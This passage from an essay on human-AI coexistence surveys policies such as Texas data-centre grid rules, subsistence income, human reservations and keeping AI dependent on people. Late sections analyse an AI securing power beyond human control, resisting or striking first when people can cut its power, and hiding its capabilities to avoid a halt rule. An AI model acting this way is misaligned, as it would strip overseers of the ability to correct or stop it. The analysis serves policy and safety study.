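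An agreement to protect only AIs' property may be the most serious of these dangers. In the 1830s, the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokee and forced them off their land to what is now Oklahoma. As guive points out, this hurt the United States by making other tribes less willing to trust its offers. But white settlers kept trusting each other's deeds. They could see who was losing land and had little reason to think they would be next. AIs could probably tell themselves apart from people just as easily. The best answer guive offers is that different AIs may develop gradually and join organisations that also include people. If a conflict broke out, each side might then include both people and AIs.

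Even if the law held, it would protect only what people owned. People with enough property could live on the income, as Hanson hoped, but people who lived on wages could lose their livelihood without anyone breaking the law.

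## How should the resources that AI systems depend on be arranged?

People still decide who gets a grid connection, who may own land and what goals AI systems learn. They could use these decisions to reduce competition between AI and humans, to keep AI dependent on humans, or to make AI care about humans, but these aims can conflict. For example, a data centre with its own power plant competes less with nearby households for electricity, but the local utility can't cut off its power.

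### Separate supplies and rules for shortages

Gause's *P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria* lived together because they fed in different parts of the tube. A data centre can likewise supply its own power, or draw on the grid only when there is enough for everyone. Either arrangement reduces niche overlap, which makes it easier for the weaker competitor to survive.

Texas adopted rules of this kind in 2025. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* covers new or expanded sites that would draw more than 75 megawatts, about as much as 60,000 average American homes use. The owner must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, contribute to the cost of the connection, and put up money or security for new power lines. The owner must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that might lead it to drop this one. Otherwise, utilities might build lines for data centres that never open. In June 2026,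 Utility Dive reported that the state's grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking requests for more than 438 gigawatts, roughly five times the most its customers have ever used at once. Nearly 90% came from data centres.

Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, the law also lets it require that large sites with enough backup generation run their generators or cut their power use. Large sites that connect after 2025 must let utilities cut their power during rolling blackouts, except for some critical industrial and gas facilities.

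Suppose customers want 80 gigawatts, 10 of them for data centres, but power plants can supply only 76. If everyone loses the same proportion, data centres lose 0.5 gigawatts and other customers lose 3.5. If only data centres are cut, they lose 4 gigawatts and the others lose nothing. The Texas law makes this possible, but it doesn't require utilities to cut data centres before homes.

A data centre that takes over the output of an existing power plant does not really have its own supply, because other customers lose the power it gains. The law therefore makes regulators review most such deals. A plant that could supply the grid on demand must still offer it at least as much power as before when an emergency is coming. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, reports that regulators approved one such site in July on condition that it cut its power use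 rapidly in grid emergencies.

Regulators can weaken the rules once companies object. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that in September 2026, Texas regulators dropped a non-refundable connection fee they had proposed in March and extended developers' deadlines. A month earlier, Governor Greg Abbott had paused new connections while the state audited the queue, which had reached 474 gigawatts. Developers also get their security back after meeting their targets and operating for a set period, so the security protects other customers better against a data centre that never opens than against one that closes after ten years.

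PJM, the grid operator for part of the eastern United States, has had trouble getting its rules approved. It wanted to cut power during shortages to large users that had not brought new generation to match their demand. In October 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed studying large users and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

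Rules like these suit today's disputes between companies and households. They would do less to protect people from an AI population that could outbid them for everything else, since a large enough advantage eliminates a competitor even when the two need few of the same resources. Separate power plants would also still compete for the same turbines.

### Setting resources aside for people

Korinek lists three policies for a world in which machines compete with people for scarce land or energy: a subsistence income, a "human reservation" and steering technological progress.

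A subsistence income is a regular payment large enough to live on, and it becomes easier to afford as machines improve. Suppose that, in the earlier example with 100 units of land, machines multiply until they use everything people don't. Keeping 100 people alive then takes a third of all output if each machine does the work of four people, but only a ninth if each does the work of ten.

A fixed payment would protect people poorly, because the owners of machines might bid up the price of food and energy. The payment would have to rise with those prices or come as food and electricity. Even then, people would depend on a payer that didn't need them, which is the objection Kulveit and colleagues raised to taxing AI profits.

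A human reservation gives people restricted property rights in the scarce resource itself. For example, they might not be allowed to sell it. In Korinek's model, a person's work may pay only a quarter of what she needs, so without that rule she might sell her land in a bad year and have no rent to live on in the next.

The rules must also specify whether machines may use the reserved land. Suppose people own half the land in the example and machines own the rest. If people live entirely by working their own half without machines, it supports 50 of them. If they can rent it to machines and work anywhere, about 93 can live. Renting is better as long as the machines pay, but people might be unable to evict tenants much stronger than they are.

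Native American reservations show how such protection can fail. In 1887 the United States government, which was supposed to protect the reservations, began dividing tribal land into private plots that their owners could eventually sell. It also sold much of what it called surplus land to settlers. Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934.

Governments could steer technology by funding machines that use less energy or that make human workers more productive. More efficient machines help people only if people own the scarce resource. Suppose a machine that does the work of four people needs half as much upkeep as before. If people own all the land, the land can now support 229 people instead of 133. But machines can now cover their upkeep on half the pay, so pay for a unit of work falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and a person without land would be worse off. Governments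 would also have to choose among technologies before anyone knew their effects, and rival countries might not make the same choices.

### Keeping AI dependent on people

People could instead try to keep AI dependent on things only humans can supply, such as chips, power and repairs. This kind of dependence kept the two yeast strains together in nutrient-poor liquid, and in Mohseni's bargaining model it is the only reason for an AI that doesn't care about people to support them.

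Laws that require companies to employ people would not make AI systems depend on human workers. New Jersey has banned self-service petrol stations since 1949. The ban gives attendants jobs but no power over drivers, who could fill their own tanks if it were lifted. Similarly, a data centre that has to employ human technicians doesn't depend on them if robots could do the repairs. Keeping AI dependent on people means not building enough robots to do all the work.

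Reserving the work that AI depends on for people would be expensive. Suppose AI needs a million technicians who cost $80,000 each a year, and robots could do the work for a quarter as much. Using people would cost an extra $60 billion a year, and the technicians couldn't do other work. People would also have to keep doing dangerous jobs, such as mining. Any company or country that automated anyway would save money, so the restriction would have to apply to all of them.

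A few inputs that are hard to replace would be easier to control. The Dutch company ASML, for example, has long been the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* discusses proposals by Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024) to govern AI by controlling computing.

Whoever controlled the input would have the leverage. A company that could shut down AI, for example, might use that power to raise its prices. In Mohseni's example of an elite that controls computing, everyone else needs an alignment of 0.96 once independence reaches 0.9, while the elite still needs none. People can be better off on average even when most are worse off, so Mohseni recommends asking who benefits from control of computing as well as whether it makes AI safer.

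Control over an input also gives others a reason to find a substitute. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese companies have responded partly by developing their own. People may also lose the skills that made them useful. Clover's bacteria were still poor partners after the fertilizer was gone, and people who had left repairs to machines for a generation might no longer do them well.

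### Is it fair to make AI dependent on purpose?

Around 1900, mining companies in the coal towns of West Virginia often owned the miners' houses and paid the miners partly in scrip, tokens for use at the company store. A miner who went on strike could lose his home. People who deliberately kept AI systems dependent on them for power and repairs would have similar control over those systems.

This arrangement could wrong AI systems if they have interests, especially if they could neither refuse work nor find another supplier. Nobody has settled whether they do, and *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* deliberately leaves their moral status open. Dependence alone isn't unjust, since people in cities depend on farmers. The miners, by contrast, had little chance to bargain or leave because one company controlled their work, homes and shopping. Rules about when people may cut off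 an AI system's power, with a right of appeal, would make the arrangement fairer, though it could also become more dangerous if an appeal delayed a shutdown.

Control can also provoke resistance. In 1921 about 10,000 armed miners marched against the coal companies' hold on southern West Virginia. An AI system could resist without feeling resentment. If people could defeat its goals by cutting its power, it would have a reason to secure a supply they didn't control. Deliberately keeping AI dependent is therefore easier to defend as a temporary precaution, while people find out whether they can trust it, than as a permanent arrangement.

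### Goals that leave enough for people

An AI that cared about people would leave them resources even if it needed nothing from them. Mohseni cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who argues that AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. A baby has no work to offer and no bargaining power. Yoshida and Man likewise had to build concern for the partner into their agents' goals.

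An AI may leave people the resources they need even if it cares little about them, as long as extra resources do little for its other goals. Suppose an AI completes a task 99% of the time with one gigawatt of power and 99.99% of the time with two. People need the second gigawatt to keep their old standard of living, worth 0.63 in Mohseni's units. If the AI's alignment is 0.05, it counts the gain from taking the power as 0.95 × 0.0099, or about 0.01, and the harm to people as 0.05 × 0.63, or about 0.03, so it leaves them the power. If the second gigawatt instead raised its output from 1 to 2, it would count the gain as 0.95 and take the power.

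Even in the first case, an AI with no concern for people would take the second gigawatt for a slightly better chance of success. When an AI's goal is limited, weak concern for people is enough to prevent this, but some concern is still necessary.

Unlike most of the others, this option addresses what an AI would do once it no longer needed people. It is also the hardest to carry out, because developers can't yet reliably check what goals their training has produced. They may earn more from systems with open-ended goals, too. Mohseni wants people to use the time their leverage gives them to develop ways to verify alignment and make AI's goals satiable.

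### Property and contracts for AI systems

An AI with the property and contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would risk losing its income from trade if it attacked people.

Courts would need a way to hold such an AI to its promises. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe giving AI agents a legal identity, so that others can sue them, and assets that a court can seize. Suppose an agent can gain $50,000 by breaking a contract and has a 50% chance of losing in court. Unless it has at least $100,000 at risk, it can expect to profit from the breach. If it owns only $10,000, its expected profit is $45,000.

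The alternative is to register every agent to a person or company that is responsible for what the agent does. But Hadfield and Koh point out that the law seldom holds people liable for harm they could not foresee or prevent. Someone who tells an agent to make a million dollars may foresee little of what it will do.

Giving AIs property also conflicts with reserving resources for people. A compromise would let AIs own money and computers but not farmland, water or power plants. The Philippines has a similar rule for foreigners, who can do business there and lease land but generally can't own it. Because people try to get around such limits, the country has had a law since 1936 against using Filipinos as front men, and AI systems could use human front men too.

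In a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes (2023), which Hadfield and Koh describe, machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some mutant machines multiply faster than the rest, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over until machines make only machines and people consume nothing. This extreme result depends on buyers never learning to detect the mutants. The model is a good argument for testing and registering AI agents before they can trade, which Hadfield and Koh compare to licensing a profession.

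Salib and Goldstein grant that their proposal doesn't cover AIs that need nothing from people and would risk nothing by attacking them. For protection against such AIs, people would have to rely on the AIs' own interest in secure property, which is the basis of guive's argument.

### Keeping the relationship reciprocal and reversible

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* recommends "conditional mutualism under governance," in which institutions keep adjusting the relationship between people and AI systems. People would set the limits within which AI systems could learn and act. Both sides would have to benefit, and people could pause or undo what the systems did. The systems should not manipulate people or foster unhealthy attachment. People could challenge important decisions, and developers, regulators, courts and the public would share oversight.

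The paper tests the idea in a simulation that tracks human welfare, AI development, governance and conflict. Its coexistence index is high when the first three are high and conflict is low. Its domination index measures AI's advantage over people and their institutions.

| Governance | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
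| Excessive | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

Excessive governance scores badly partly because the index counts AI development as a benefit, so people who cared only about avoiding domination might be content with that much governance. The simulation also can't show that real institutions would reduce conflict, because its equations assume that governance does.

The outcome also depended on the starting point. When the researcher varied the initial levels of AI development and governance, 52.5% of the combinations led to coexistence and 40.5% led to AI domination, which mostly happened when AI began highly developed. These results illustrate why institutions might work better if people set them up early, though the percentages aren't probabilities.

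Parts of the Texas law show what reversibility could mean for electricity. At least every five years, regulators must review open-ended conditions on data centres that share existing power plants. But a new arrangement goes ahead automatically if regulators miss their 60-day deadline to decide on it, so delay favours the data centre. Shared oversight can also cause delays, as PJM found when FERC rejected its plan, partly to protect the states' authority.

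### Acting while people still have leverage

Mohseni recommends measuring both how capable AI is and how much of the labour, chips and power behind it still requires people. A test of capability wouldn't reveal that a company had automated the last human step in making chips. Companies could report, for example, how long each mine, factory and power plant would keep running if all its workers stayed at home. Someone would have to combine these reports, because AI could still depend on people if a single essential part of this supply chain did.

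He also wants people to set the terms of the relationship while they can still halt the development of independent AI. Alaskans did something similar with their oil. In 1976, a year before their main pipeline opened, they amended the state constitution to put part of the oil revenue into a permanent fund. Politicians can't spend the principal, and the fund later began paying every resident a yearly dividend. But the constitution doesn't guarantee the dividend, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half. Even terms set early may protect only what they state explicitly, and an advanced AI might find gaps its makers missed.

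Mohseni argues that people should also keep the ability to hurt AI, because that will be their only leverage once it no longer needs them. The equipment that lets Texas utilities cut a data centre's power in a storm could serve this purpose. But this power also gives an AI a reason to strike first, the kind of danger Hobbes warned about. The danger is smaller if people have clear rules for when they will use the power and the AI can trust them to follow those rules.

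A rule to halt every AI above some level of capability would give capable systems a reason to hide what they can do. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to an AI, and tests catch 60% of attempts to hide. Hiding then gives it a 40% chance of continuing, worth 4, so it will hide if the drawbacks of hiding amount to less than 4. Mohseni shows that this applies to aligned systems too, since they may value continuing. He therefore advises against basing the decision to halt an AI on capability alone.

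The last recommendation is to keep expected sanctions high enough to stop uncaring AIs from spreading, and to choose monitors from outside the AI population they watch.

| Option | Condition it tries to secure | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate supplies and shortage rules | Low niche overlap, and priority for people when power is short | AI still competes for turbines, chips and land |
| Subsistence income | People can afford to live without selling their labour | The payer stops needing people and cuts the payment |
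| Human reservation | People keep enough of the limiting resource | Whoever enforces it wants the land |
| Steering technology | Machines add more for people than they use | People don't own what becomes valuable, or rival countries steer differently |
| Keeping AI dependent | Low independence, so AI gains by supporting people | AI finds substitutes, or a small group keeps the benefits |
| Caring and satiable goals | AI leaves people enough even when it doesn't need them | Training produces other goals |
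| Property and contracts for AIs | AI gains more from trade than from conflict | People have nothing left that AI wants |
| Conditional mutualism under governance | Both sides benefit, and people can reverse mistakes | Oversight is too weak, too slow or too strict |
| Terms fixed early | People keep today's bargaining power in later agreements | A stronger AI breaks or evades the terms |
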